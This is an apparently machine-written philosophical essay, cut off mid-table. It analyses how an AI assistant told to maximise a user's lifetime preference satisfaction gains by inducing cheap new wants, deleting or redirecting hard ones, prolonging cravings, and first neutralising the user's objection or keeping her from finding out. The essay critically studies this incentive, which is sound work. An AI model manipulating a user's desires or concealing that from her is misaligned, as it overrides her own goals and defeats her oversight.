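# Incentives for a preference-summing AI assistant to cultivate easily satisfied desires

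## What it means to maximise a person's lifetime preference satisfaction

A preference-summing AI assistant is instructed only to get its user as much of what the user wants as possible, added up over the user's whole life. Stronger and longer-lasting wants count for more. But people's wants change, and an assistant that someone talks to every day can influence those changes. Giving the user new wants that are easy to satisfy may therefore be an easier way to reach a high total than satisfying the wants the user already has.

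*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she made that request.

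The assistant has done well by the measure its designers chose. Whether it has benefited Alice depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers call this well-being, and the designers' measure resembles one of the leading theories of it.

### Desire satisfaction as a theory of well-being

On the desire-satisfaction theory, getting what you want is in itself good for you, and not getting it is in itself bad for you. A want is satisfied when the thing wanted is the case and frustrated when it isn't. Heathwood (2016) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that the person need not know about it or feel fulfilled. Someone who wants not to be deceived, but whose friends are deceiving them, has a frustrated want however contented they feel. Similarly, if Alice wants to be healthy, cheering her up does nothing to satisfy that want, so an assistant working to this standard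 has to improve her health or change what she wants.

The theory needs a way to get from single desires to the value of a whole life. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls a version of it Summative if it counts all of a person's desires and adds up the results. Each fulfilled desire gets a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, with the size set by the desire's intensity. Any unit will do, Parfit notes, so long as we can compare the strengths of different desires. He rejected the summative version, and his main example was an addictive drug that creates a strong, easily met craving every morning. He preferred to count only people's preferences about their lives, or large parts of them, taken as a whole. The summative version still has defenders, including Heathwood (2005), who in *The Problem of Defective Desires* sets the value of a satisfaction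 at exactly the intensity of the desire, the value of a frustration at minus that intensity, and the value of a life at the sum.

Heathwood reports that most or all desire theorists agree that stronger desires matter more, but that there is "less consensus" on whether it matters how long someone has had the desire. Parfit writes in an aside that, on theories that count past desires, the number assigned to a desire's fulfilment may also depend on how long the person had the desire, and that this may be a weakness.

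Parfit gives his reason in the main text of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man works for fifty years to save Venice. Throughout that time his two strongest desires are that the city survive and that he be one of its saviours, and he wants both even if he later stops caring about them. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and does stop caring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the old desires had an intensity of 8 for fifty years, which makes 400, and that the new passion has an intensity of 10 for five years, which makes 50. The old desire counts for eight times as much, so on this theory it would be worse for the man to stop paying into the Venice fund, even though he doesn't want to pay and never will again. Parfit thought this conclusion might embarrass the theory's supporters, and that seems right.

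There is a decent argument for weighting desires by how long a person holds them as well as by their strength. A driver in a rage may want very badly to shout at another motorist, and may also have wanted for years, moderately, to finish writing a book. If only strength at the moment of fulfilment counts, shouting benefits the driver more than finishing the book. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, therefore takes a desire's average strength over its lifetime and magnifies it by the length of time the person holds it. The simplest way to do this is to multiply strength by time, but Mariqueo-Russell would have each further unit of time add less than the one before, perhaps eventually nothing, because otherwise weak old desires would outweigh strong new ones. Mariqueo-Russell names Krister Bykvist as an earlier and more tentative supporter of weighting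 by duration, and concedes that the weighting can make it better for a person to delay satisfying a desire.

Heathwood doubts that the wait should count at all. On that view, the value of a satisfaction depends on how long a person wants something while having it, and how intensely they want it during that time. Years of longing beforehand add nothing. So a designer who multiplies a desire's intensity by its full duration, with no cap, is using a rule that some desire theorists reject and that Mariqueo-Russell, who is sympathetic to it, would modify.

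### The basic formula

With that caution, the instruction to the assistant is to make this number as large as possible:

Score = Σ Iᵢ × Dᵢ × Sᵢ

Suppose a woman wants a dog. The lowercase *i* labels each of her wants, so the dog might be want 1. *I* is the want's intensity, say 4 on the scale the designers use for all her wants. *D* is its duration, or how long she wants a dog, say 10 years. *S* is satisfaction, which is +1 if she has a dog and −1 if she doesn't. With a dog, this want contributes 4 × 10 × (+1) = +40 to her score. If her landlord forbids pets throughout, it contributes −40, so an assistant that persuaded the landlord at the start to let her have a dog would raise her score by 80.

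The Σ means we do the same for every want in her life and add the results. Suppose she also wants a shorter commute for 5 years, with an intensity of 3, and never gets it. That want contributes −15. If she has the dog, her total for the two wants is +25.

Intensity is hard to estimate because a desire's strength isn't the same as how strongly a person feels it. Mariqueo-Russell points out that a person can forget about wanting to pay off a credit card, and feel nothing, without ceasing to want it. A smoker who has quit may feel a passing urge for a cigarette far more vividly than the stronger, settled desire not to smoke. An assistant would overrate such urges if it estimated *I* from how vivid they felt or from what the smoker did in a weak moment.

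### What the formula leaves open

Summing a person's satisfied desires requires deciding which desires to count. Philosophers usually leave out desires that are only a means to something else. In Heathwood's example, you want to turn on a CD player only in order to hear the Pixies, and only hearing the band benefits you. An assistant that counted both desires would count the same benefit twice, and could raise its total further by breaking every plan into smaller steps. Parfit also leaves out desires that aren't about the person's own life. If you meet a sick stranger and hope for a cure, he thinks, you are no better off if the stranger recovers without your ever hearing of it. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that this excludes too much, such as a devoted fan's desire that the team win.

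Other theorists count what people would want if they had all the facts, which excludes a thirsty person's desire to drink from a river they don't know is polluted. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to pursue it, and counts only genuine attraction. This would make it hard for a designer to identify the desires that count, because clicks and purchases are evidence of a disposition but may not be evidence of attraction.

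What *D* measures is also unsettled. Suppose the woman gets her dog after six of the ten years. If the want counts as satisfied and *D* is the whole ten years, she scores +40. If *D* is only the four years in which she both wants a dog and has one, she scores +16. If the six years without a dog also count as frustration, she scores −8.

Parfit was right that the choice of unit makes no difference, but the choice of zero matters more than anything else in the formula. A want that the woman never has contributes nothing, a satisfied want contributes something positive and a frustrated want something negative. Suppose the designers had scored satisfaction as 0 and frustration as −2 instead. If her wants were fixed, along with their strengths and durations, this would change no decision, because the total for every possible life would fall by the same amount. If wants can come and go, it changes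 a great deal, because a new satisfied want no longer raises the score. The designers can't assume that wants will stay fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems affect preferences, starts from the premise that interacting with such a system can change what people want, by intention or as a by-product of optimisation.

Finally, when a person's wants can change, the summing objective scores each possible life by the wants which that life contains. This follows Parfit, who takes account of the wants a person would have in each alternative because he shows that considering only the person's actual wants leads to contradiction. Suppose you stay at home to read *King Lear* and never regret it, but would never have regretted going to a party instead. Judged only by the wants you actually end up with, each evening would have been better than the other.

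Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, together with a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop you missing your old life. The new life would satisfy far more of the wants you had while living it. Heathwood accepts that it would therefore be a better life for you, but wouldn't take the offer and doesn't think refusing is irrational. An assistant with the summing objective, however, would have to get you to take the pill if the new life scored higher after subtracting whatever wants the move frustrated along the way.

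Sometimes no later self is glad of the change. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. Alice's case is easier because the later Alice is content, but her earlier and later selves still disagree. The summing objective counts her wish to be healthy only while she has it, so once she loses the wish, it no longer counts against what follows.

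### Why anyone would give an AI this aim

The desire theory is attractive partly because of its reputation for being less paternalistic than its rivals. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) notes this reputation and explains that, on the desire theory, you are well off if you get what you want, even if you don't enjoy yourself. The economist John Harsanyi said that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. Companies whose assistants advise millions of people have an obvious reason to like a standard that seems to keep the company's own values out of the advice.

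In AI, the idea is most closely associated with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. Quanta Magazine lists this as the first of his three principles. The other two are that the machine should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

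Russell argued against giving machines fixed goals because designers can't list everything people care about and weight it correctly, and a machine will pursue whatever incomplete goal they write down. YouTube's recommendation algorithm was a standard example at the time. The company wanted more viewing time, and critics found the algorithm recommending increasingly extreme videos. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off.

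Russell's first principle is looser than the summing objective because it doesn't specify how to weigh a strong want against a lasting one. He also anticipated the problem with Alice. He named changing preferences as one of two major challenges for his approach, and suggested that machines should learn which ways of changing their preferences people would accept. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, cite the same book for the warning that a system built simply to satisfy users' future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

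The exact summing objective is an idealisation, not a description of how companies train current assistants. No training run starts from a list of everything a user will ever want, with strengths and dates. According to Carroll and colleagues, existing methods generally maximise a single fixed reward function, a rule that gives a number to each event, as if preferences never changed. Developers also have only crude evidence of what users want. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists response ratings, reworded queries and conversation length, all of which may reflect satisfaction in the moment and diverge from the user's own goals or long-term values. The review also finds no real-world benchmarks that track how users' preferences develop over long periods, so at present nobody could check a lifetime total.

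Some deployed systems have objectives fairly close in structure to the summing objective. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward, typically add up clicks and other engagement, and each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system in effect maximises the sum of a person's evaluations, each made from their outlook at the time. If the system counted satisfied wants instead of clicks and summed them over a lifetime, it would have very nearly the summing objective.

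## Calculating what the objective gains from a new, cheap want

Suppose a user called Mara wants to write a novel. On the designers' scale this want has an intensity of 9, and she will hold it for the next 20 years. Her assistant can help by keeping her mornings free, reading her drafts and talking her out of giving up. That would take 80 of the 100 units of effort the assistant has available for her. Effort here can stand for any limited resource the assistant uses, such as computing time or Mara's attention.

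The assistant can also give Mara new wants. It might show her a word puzzle every day at breakfast until she looks forward to it. She would then want her daily puzzle with an intensity of 3, also for 20 years, and inducing this want and continuing to meet it would take only 2 units of effort. Suppose many other small wants have the same figures. All of these figures are invented.

If *D* is the whole time she holds a want, the novel contributes 9 × 20 = 180 to her score if she gets it written and −180 if she doesn't. Each small want contributes 3 × 20 = 60 when the assistant meets it. Here are three of the plans open to the assistant:

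| Plan | Effort | From the novel | From small wants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novel alone | 80 | +180 | 0 | 180 |
| The novel and ten small wants | 100 | +180 | +600 | 780 |
| Fifty small wants and no novel | 100 | −180 | +3,000 | 2,820 |

An assistant that maximises the score will give Mara the fifty small wants and ignore the novel. She will spend 20 years wanting to write it without doing so, and her score will be more than fifteen times what it would have been if the assistant had helped her write it.

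### Score per unit of effort

An assistant with limited effort gets a high total by putting each unit of effort where it adds the most points. So we need to know how many points each want adds per unit of effort.

Satisfying a want that Mara already has moves its contribution from −*I* × *D* to +*I* × *D*, a gain of twice *I* × *D*. A new want starts from zero, so creating and satisfying it gains *I* × *D* only once. That gives two rates:

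Helping with an existing want = (2 × I × D) ÷ effort to satisfy it

Creating a new want = (I × D) ÷ (effort to induce it + effort to satisfy it)

This is 360 ÷ 80, or 4.5 points per unit of effort, for the novel and 60 ÷ 2, or 30 points per unit, for the puzzle. When effort is limited, the objective rewards creating new wants and neglecting an old one if the new wants yield more points per unit.

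Existing wants start with a two-to-one advantage. A new want as strong and long-lasting as the one for the novel would have to take fewer than 40 units to satisfy, half what the novel takes, for the assistant to do better by creating it. This gives existing wants some protection, but not much, because the advantage is fixed, while the ratio between what a life's ambition takes and what a breakfast puzzle takes has no upper limit. In Mara's case that ratio is forty to one.

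The result doesn't depend on the exact figures. If each small want took 12 units instead of 2, satisfying eight of them and skipping the novel would score 300, while the novel plus one of them would score 240. But the small wants have to last, because a puzzle craze that wore off in under three years would bring in fewer points per unit than the novel.

A real Mara would also run out of time. Fifty pastimes at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours, and any that she couldn't fit in would count as frustrated, at −60 each. So a competent assistant would look for wants that take none of her time. For example, if she already lives near a bakery, it could get her to want to live near one.

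### What the incentive depends on

For the objective to reward what the assistant does to Mara, four things have to be true:

1. The assistant can change what the user wants.
2. A new want earns credit when it is satisfied.
3. New wants bring in points more cheaply than old ones.
4. The user's objection to the change doesn't outweigh the credit.

The assistant neglects the novel because the new want is easier to satisfy, but it would add wants even if they were not easier. After helping with the novel, it has 20 units of effort left and no other use for them, so it gains by creating any new want worth more than zero. If a designer made sure the assistant always had effort to spare, it would help Mara with her novel but would still keep creating new wants for her.

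Advertising and fashion suggest that changing what people want isn't very hard. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, says that the algorithms which choose content on social media will learn to make people's clicks more predictable, because predictable people click more. This is only modest support, since his source is a magazine article he co-wrote and being predictable isn't the same as being easy to satisfy. He also lists the incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy among the open questions for his approach to AI. He treats it as a practical problem, separate from the philosophical one of how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change.

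Some desire theorists would defend giving credit for new wants, though it may look like an oversight by the designers. Heathwood discusses a man who watches late-night infomercials and comes to want a vacuum-powered haircutting device. If he has lost interest by the time it arrives, getting it does him no good, because he has to still want it while he has it. If he broke his budget to buy it, he may be worse off overall. But if he is glad to see it and stays glad, Heathwood thinks that he has benefited and that an objectionable origin isn't enough to make a desire defective.

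This seems right about the haircutting device. It would be strange to tell a contented customer that the purchase did him no good because an advertisement gave him the idea. But Mara's puzzles pass the same test, since she still wants them when she gets them. The summing objective even accounts for the equivalent of the broken budget by subtracting 180 for the novel she never writes, but the fifty small wants add more than that.

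### Outweighing the user's objection

Mara would probably mind if she found out. Suppose she regrets what the assistant did to her for all 20 years, with an intensity of 10, which is more than she cares about the novel. The regret takes 10 × 20 = 200 off her score, and four small wants are enough to make up for that. With the regret included, the fifty small wants score 2,620 and the novel with ten small wants scores 580. Both are still higher than the 180 for the novel alone.

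That may be unfair to Mara, because she might have wanted all along for the assistant to leave her wants as they are. In that case the assistant gains 200 by respecting her wish and loses 200 by violating it, so her objection makes a difference of 400. The novel alone now scores 380. But seven small wants make up that difference, and the assistant can create fifty. Her objection would need an intensity above 66, more than seven times that of her wish to write the book, to keep the novel ahead of all fifty.

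Mara's objection counts as one more want, so however strongly she holds it, it contributes only its intensity times its duration. The formula doesn't limit how many small wants can be weighed against it. The result would be different if she objected to each new want separately, and at least as strongly as she held that want, because every puzzle would then bring its own penalty. But people who dislike being manipulated usually have one general objection to it rather than a separate objection to each new want.

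Parfit's example of an addictive drug works like Mara's assistant, but with strong wants instead of many weak ones. Parfit tells someone who accepts a summative theory that he is about to make their life go better by injecting them with a drug. From then on, they will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if an hour passes without an injection. Parfit will provide ample supplies, so they will be able to inject themselves at once every morning. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of their days will be the same as now.

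Most people would turn this down, and Parfit supposes that you would always regret it if he went ahead. Your desire not to become an addict would be frustrated, and so would your later desire to be cured. He argues that these desires would still probably be much weaker than the craving. The drug does you no harm and never runs out, so you don't have a very strong reason to object to it. You might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and remembering to carry supplies would be a nuisance. But you would wake with an extremely strong desire every morning for the rest of your life, and you would satisfy it every time.

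Suppose each morning's craving has an intensity of 10 and your regret has an intensity of 3. Even if we count the regret again every day, each day adds a net 7. (If duration counts as well as intensity, the total also depends on how long each craving lasts.) So on a summative theory, Parfit has benefited you by making you an addict. He found this implausible, and thought that having and satisfying these desires was in no way better for you. He also thought the example was unusual only in its details. In countless real cases, he wrote, one of two ways of living would satisfy more of a person's particular desires, but the person would prefer the other, whichever they actually lived.

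Heathwood replies that the case may be impossible as Parfit describes it. You strongly want the injection, know you are getting it, and still want it while you get it, yet you supposedly feel no pleasure. This is hard to imagine, and it conflicts with Parfit's own account of pleasure, on which an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it. If the injections are pleasant, harmless and always available, Heathwood can't see how they differ from the morning coffee that a friend introduced you to. The word "addiction" is also misleading, because psychologists reserve it for habits that cause serious distress or harm.

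The one difference is that you don't want to be addicted. Heathwood doubts that this objection should defeat satisfactions that are stronger and come every day. Someone with a severe religious upbringing might disapprove of certain innocent pleasures but regularly enjoy them anyway. It would be best for that person to lose the disapproval, but failing that, they are better off having the pleasures and putting up with the disapproval.

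This is a good reply for the coffee drinker, and it works just as well for the plan in which Mara gets her novel and ten small wants. But Parfit specified that the rest of your life would go on as before, as it does for most people who drink coffee. Mara loses her life's ambition to the fifty puzzles, yet under Heathwood's summing rule the life with the puzzles is still better for her.

Heathwood can also deny credit for the drug if the craving is a mere compulsion. He compares Parfit's addict to a man in an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn. The man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't enjoy the radio or care what is on. If only genuine attraction counts, he gains nothing by turning on radios, and the addict gains nothing from an injection that holds no appeal. An assistant working to this standard couldn't score by giving Mara a compulsion to do word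 puzzles. It would have to get her to like them, which doesn't sound much harder.

### Making people want what is already so

The effort that goes into a puzzle is split between inducing the want and meeting it, so a want for something that is already the case takes only the first part. If that part is one of the two units, the assistant can create a hundred wants instead of fifty, and without the novel the score rises to 6,000 − 180 = 5,820. The wants can also be stronger than 3, because the formula doesn't require strong wants to be for important things. If the intensity scale stops at 10 and strong wants take no more effort to induce than weak ones, a hundred of them score 20,000 − 180 = 19,820.

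*Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, by Zinke, distinguishes changing the facts to fit a preference from changing the preference to fit the facts. If Ann has a banana and would rather have an apple, you can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Anyone who cares only about total preference satisfaction can therefore delete every preference that the world doesn't satisfy, then create preferences, as strong as possible, for whatever happens to be true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, they can make Ann desperate for it to be even. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that does this to everyone plugged into it, so that they all want the world to be exactly as it is.

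Deleting wants can raise the score even when the assistant creates no new ones. Getting Mara to give up on the novel at the start removes a loss of 180, which is better for the score than helping her write it as long as it takes less than 40 units. Some wants are impossible to satisfy. *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006) opens with Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, whose life still revolves around his love for Catherine long after her death. An assistant maximising Heathcliff's score could only get him to stop wanting her or outweigh the frustrated want with a great many satisfied ones.

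Forbidding the assistant to add or delete wants would not remove the incentive, because the assistant could still change what existing wants are about. Zinke remarks in a footnote that the machine seems just as wrong if this is all it may do. Suppose the assistant changes Mara's ambition from writing a good novel to owning a few, which she already does, and leaves the ambition's strength and duration the same. Her score goes up by 360, as it would if she had written the book. The assistant will prefer changing her ambition to helping her write whenever the change takes less than 80 units.

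Zinke also considers whether preferences about preferences could stop the machine. For example, Ann may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to interfere with that ambition. Zinke answers that the machine can avoid violating either preference by changing the one against interference first and the ambition afterwards. Mara's assistant would have good reason to work in this order. If it can get her not to mind with 2 units of effort, it avoids losing 200 points to her regret, which is a gain of 100 points per unit, compared with 30 for a puzzle. The method fails only for a preference that forbids interference with itself, since changing it would violate it. Zinke points out that the machine could simply outweigh such a preference.

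*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, arrives at a similar device by asking which desires we should use to judge a change of desire. If we use the ones a person has beforehand, almost every change looks like a mistake, because you are less likely to get what you now want once you stop trying to get it. On this view, we should never have given up our childhood desires. If we use the desires a person has afterwards, each new desire favours itself. When you could come to want either a trip to Mars or a woodworking hobby, it seems sensible to break the tie by choosing the one you can satisfy. But if desires are better for being easy to satisfy, the best ones are those already satisfied. The summing objective judges each life by the wants it contains, so an assistant with this objective already has a reason to favour easily satisfied desires.

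*The Desire Machine* describes a machine that performs minor neurosurgery on you, after which you desire everything that actually happens. It contrasts this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates whatever experiences people want. The experience machine is a problem for hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter. A desire theorist can refuse to get in, because people in a simulation don't really have the things they want. But the desire machine leaves people in the real world, where they really do have everything they want.

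The people who come out of the desire machine are in a bad way. They approve of everything, including all the injustice in the world, so they have no reason to do anything, and they sink into lethargy. None of this costs any points. The formula counts satisfied and frustrated wants, and someone who never again tries to change anything has none of the frustrated kind. (The paper's own solution is to give more weight to wants for things that are worth wanting.)

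In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) considered an extremely capable machine with the goal of maximising the satisfaction of human desires. They thought it could probably score higher by rewiring people to be perfectly satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building and maintaining a utopia for the desires people have now, because each person's preferences are incoherent, so no world could satisfy them all, and different people's preferences conflict. Both claims are true, but the machine's incentive doesn't depend on them. It would have the same incentive with Mara, who is one person with a coherent desire to write a novel, because satisfying that desire takes a lot of effort.

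### What you accept if you accept the result

Some readers will see little wrong with the plan with fifty small wants. Mara has fifty things to enjoy and one regret, and many published novelists would trade places with her. Zinke tells readers who aren't troubled by the preference adjustment machine "that's fine!" and adds that the rest of the paper won't interest them. *The Desire Machine* mentions a similar response, which is to say that life after the machine really is better and explain away our feeling that it isn't, as some hedonists do with the experience machine.

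Anyone who accepts the puzzles because of their score has the same reason to accept anything that scores higher. A hundred desires for things that are already true score higher than fifty puzzles, and the full machine scores higher still. Accepting the puzzles but rejecting the machine therefore requires a further principle. Zinke suspects that this principle would have to appeal to something like people's autonomy or their authorship of their own preferences, and doubts that anyone who values only preference satisfaction can justify it.

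Zinke is writing about preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action maximises total preference satisfaction across everyone. If you accept the machine on that view, you have a moral duty to plug in everybody else as well as yourself. Zinke adds that the total would grow further if the machine created new beings with preferences, though the example leaves them out. An assistant that serves only Mara has no such duty to other people, but it has the same reason to plug her in.

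It would have this reason even if she refused. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined taking. Arneson has a spouse called Sam, family and friends, and a devotion to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would replace all these desires. In his version, the new desires are for things like casual sex, mindless work and television. In the post's version, he gets an obsessive and happy interest in reading about science. Either way, his life will contain more satisfaction. The post argues that if total satisfaction is all that matters, everything Arneson cares about is replaceable. It would follow that, leaving aside effects on other people and indirect consequences, we ought in principle to force the pill on him if the gain is large enough, however much he loves Sam or hates the idea of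 the pill.

People are often wrong about what is good for them, but that gives little reason to discount Arneson's refusal. The post agrees that people make mistakes by ignoring feelings they are going to have. Arneson, however, will have the new desires only if he takes the pill, so he overlooks nothing by leaving them out. If you instead accept that the pill would be better for him and rely on a moral rule against manipulating people, it's hard to see whom the rule is for, since it stops you from doing what is better for Arneson, supposedly for his sake.

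A more practical reply is that overriding people's consent destroys trust and usually turns out badly. The post accepts this as a good reason in practice, and it would give Mara's assistant some reason to hold back too, because it can't satisfy anything if she stops using it. But the assistant could also protect her trust by making sure she never finds out. Her wish for it to leave her wants alone would still be frustrated, but as we've seen, that subtracts at most 400 points.

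Finally, if Arneson's life before the pill and his life after it are too different to compare, that removes the reason to force the pill on him, but also any reason to protect him from it. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. Someone who accepts the summing objective can't be neutral, because they have to be glad about the accident if it raised the friend's score.

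## Calculating what the objective gains from prolonging a craving

An assistant with the summing objective can also gain from desires it did nothing to create. Suppose a friend tells Mara about a video game and she comes to crave it with an intensity of 5. Her assistant does her shopping, so it decides when she gets the game. It also chooses much of what she reads and watches, so it has some influence over how long she keeps wanting to play.

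Whether the assistant gains by prolonging the craving depends on how its designers measure duration. They could do so in at least three ways, each with some support in philosophy. The calculations here are only illustrations with invented figures, and the philosophers were not proposing ways to score an assistant.

### Measure one: how long she wanted it

The first measure, used to score Mara's novel and puzzles, defines duration as the whole time she holds a want, counted here in months. Suppose she will lose interest in the game as soon as she has it. If the assistant buys it after one month, the craving contributes 5 × 1 = 5 to her score. If it buys the game after 12 months, the craving contributes 5 × 12 = 60. The assistant gains 55 points by delaying the purchase for 11 months.

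The assistant wouldn't wait forever if it might miss the chance to buy the game. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that the publisher withdraws the game and Mara's craving ends in disappointment. Once she has wanted the game for *n* months, buying it scores 5*n*. Waiting another month scores 5(*n* + 1) with 98% probability and −5(*n* + 1) with 2% probability, which averages 4.8(*n* + 1). That is more than 5*n* until *n* reaches 24, so the assistant would maximize its score by making her wait two years.

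Giving later months less weight, as Mariqueo-Russell does in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (2023), reduces the assistant's gain from waiting but doesn't eliminate it. If each month counted half as much as the month before, a year's wait would score just under 10 instead of 60, and most of the gain from waiting would come in the first three months.

Mariqueo-Russell is willing to accept that delay sometimes makes a satisfaction more valuable. A desire to climb Everest before dying may start as a whim and become, over decades, part of who a person is. It's much harder to believe that a thirsty person benefits more from a glass of water by putting it off. Mariqueo-Russell has two replies to cases like this. One is that the delay frustrates other desires, such as the desire not to feel thirsty. The other is that an unfulfilled desire can be in a state of frustration or merely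 of anticipation. A child who wants to open their Christmas presents right away has a frustrated desire until Christmas, whereas someone who wants to go for a walk at any time before sunset doesn't have one until the sun goes down.

If Mara wants the game now, we should subtract something for each month she goes without it. Subtracting 5 a month gives 60 − 60 = 0 for the year's wait and 5 − 5 = 0 for the month's wait. With these numbers, the assistant neither gains nor loses by delay, though a long wait would lose points if later months also added less to the value of getting the game. If she only wants the game at some point this year, we subtract nothing, and every month of waiting raises the score. The assistant would therefore gain by persuading her that she wants it eventually rather than now.

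### Measure two: how long she wants it and has it

The second measure adds 5 for each month in which Mara wants the game and has it, and subtracts 5 for each month in which she wants it and doesn't have it. Each month the assistant puts off the purchase now turns a +5 into a −5. If she gets the game after one month and still wants it for the other eleven, the year scores −5 + 55 = +50. If she waits the whole year, it scores −60.

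Once she has the game, the objective rewards the assistant for keeping her interested in it. If she tires of it on the first day, the craving contributes −5 in total. Another year of interest would add 60 to the total, and ten more years would add 600. She could still be playing in middle age a game that she would otherwise have forgotten by the summer.

Measure two is reasonable for many other wants. Mariqueo-Russell points out that people want to keep things they already have, such as their jobs, even though they rarely think about them until something threatens them. It seems right to count each year in a job as a benefit to someone who wants that job. Under the same rule, each year of the game also counts as a benefit, which creates the assistant's incentive.

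The rule also gives low scores to desires that take a long time to satisfy. Suppose Mara finishes her novel after ten years and is glad to have written it for the ten years after that. With an intensity of 9, the first ten years contribute −90 and the second ten +90, so a successful novel scores 0. The daily puzzle earns a positive score from the first morning. Mariqueo-Russell's distinction would help, because a person who wants to write a novel at some point in her life isn't frustrated every day it remains unfinished. If we count the ten years of writing as anticipation, the novel scores +90.

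Measure two is close to what philosophers call concurrentism, the view that a desire benefits you only while you have both the desire and the thing you desire. Forrester (2023) defends it in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* against three other views about when a satisfied desire benefits you. On the first, you benefit whenever you have what you wanted, even if you have stopped wanting it. On the second, you benefit whenever you want it, even if you only get it later. On the third, you start to benefit once you have both wanted it and got it, and you continue to benefit for as long as you either want it or have it.

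Forrester argues that the size of a benefit at any moment should match the strength of the desire at that moment. A desire you no longer have has zero strength, so it would be odd if satisfying it still benefited you. Forrester also imagines a person who wants one state of affairs up to a certain time and its opposite afterwards, and who always gets the opposite of what they want at the time. Each desire is satisfied at some time, but never while the person has it. Someone who goes hungry in the morning and has to eat when full in the evening hasn't had a good day, and the evening meal doesn't retroactively improve the morning.

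An assistant would therefore get no credit for delivering the game after Mara had stopped wanting it. But the summing objective adds up her benefits over time, so her total is the strength of the want multiplied by the length of the overlap, and the assistant can always raise that total by making the overlap longer. Forrester adds the condition that you must be aware at the time that your desire is satisfied, and infers that it is rational to pay for insurance against forgetting. Under this condition, an assistant would have a reason to keep reminding Mara that she owns the game.

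Concurrentism has awkward results for people who change their minds. Mariqueo-Russell thinks that if a young environmentalist strongly wants never to fly, keeping to this for life could matter to their well-being even if the desire fades before the end. Similarly, if you lose your long-standing desire to climb a mountain moments before you reach the top, getting there still seems worth something to you. *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* argues that satisfying a desire you no longer hold benefits you in the past, when you held it.

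However, nobody thinks that every desire a person has lost still counts. Mariqueo-Russell wanted to be a zookeeper as a child and would gain nothing by becoming one now. Following Parfit, we can exclude such cases by ignoring any desire that a person wanted to satisfy only if they still had it. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives a harder case in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to be strongly against selling and is now mildly in favour. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house because of what she used to want. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it counterintuitive to frustrate a current preference to satisfy a past one.

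I expect most people would side with the sister's present wishes but the environmentalist's old ones, and any simple rule will have difficulty fitting both judgments. The choice of which wishes to count affects how much an assistant gains by making someone give up. If only present wants count, Mara's novel stops lowering the total by 9 points a year as soon as the assistant has talked her out of it. If some lost ambitions still count, talking her out of it may achieve nothing, but the assistant may also hold her to an ambition she dropped for good reasons.

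### Measure three: how often she wants it

A designer could also count episodes of the craving instead of months. If Mara wants to play once a day and does so for a year, she scores 365 × 5 = 1,825. The sum works as it did for Parfit's addictive drug, which creates a new desire every morning.

The assistant now gains by making the craving come back more often. Two satisfied cravings a day would score 3,650 over a year. The assistant can get the same score without satisfying every craving. If Mara wants to play ten times a day and manages it six times, she scores 5 × (6 − 4) = 10 a day, or 3,650 over the year, even though 1,460 of her cravings go unsatisfied.

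The total also depends on where one episode ends and the next begins. Heathwood has suggested defining desires as occurring at instants, or over very brief intervals, because a desire's intensity can change while a person is satisfying it. In Mariqueo-Russell's example, you may want to be on a rollercoaster very much at the start, hardly at all during a steep incline, and moderately towards the end. On this definition, you have a series of desires to be on the rollercoaster, each with its own intensity. This is in effect measure two with a much shorter unit of time.

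Mariqueo-Russell objects that counting a separate satisfied desire at each instant gives activities far too much weight. If an instant lasts one second, a 90-minute football match contains 5,400 satisfied desires, while reaching the summit of Everest contains one. The climber might stay glad about the summit for years, which would narrow the gap, but not if the world ended just afterwards. It would be absurd to conclude that someone with one day left should give up a life's goal for a football match. With one-second episodes, 90 minutes of Mara's video game would score 27,000, and the moment she finishes her novel would score 9.

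### Counting each want once

The obvious repair is to drop duration altogether. Each want then contributes its intensity once, as a plus if the person gets what they want and a minus if they don't. Here is how Mara's craving for the game would score over a year:

| What happens | Measure one | Measure two | Counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
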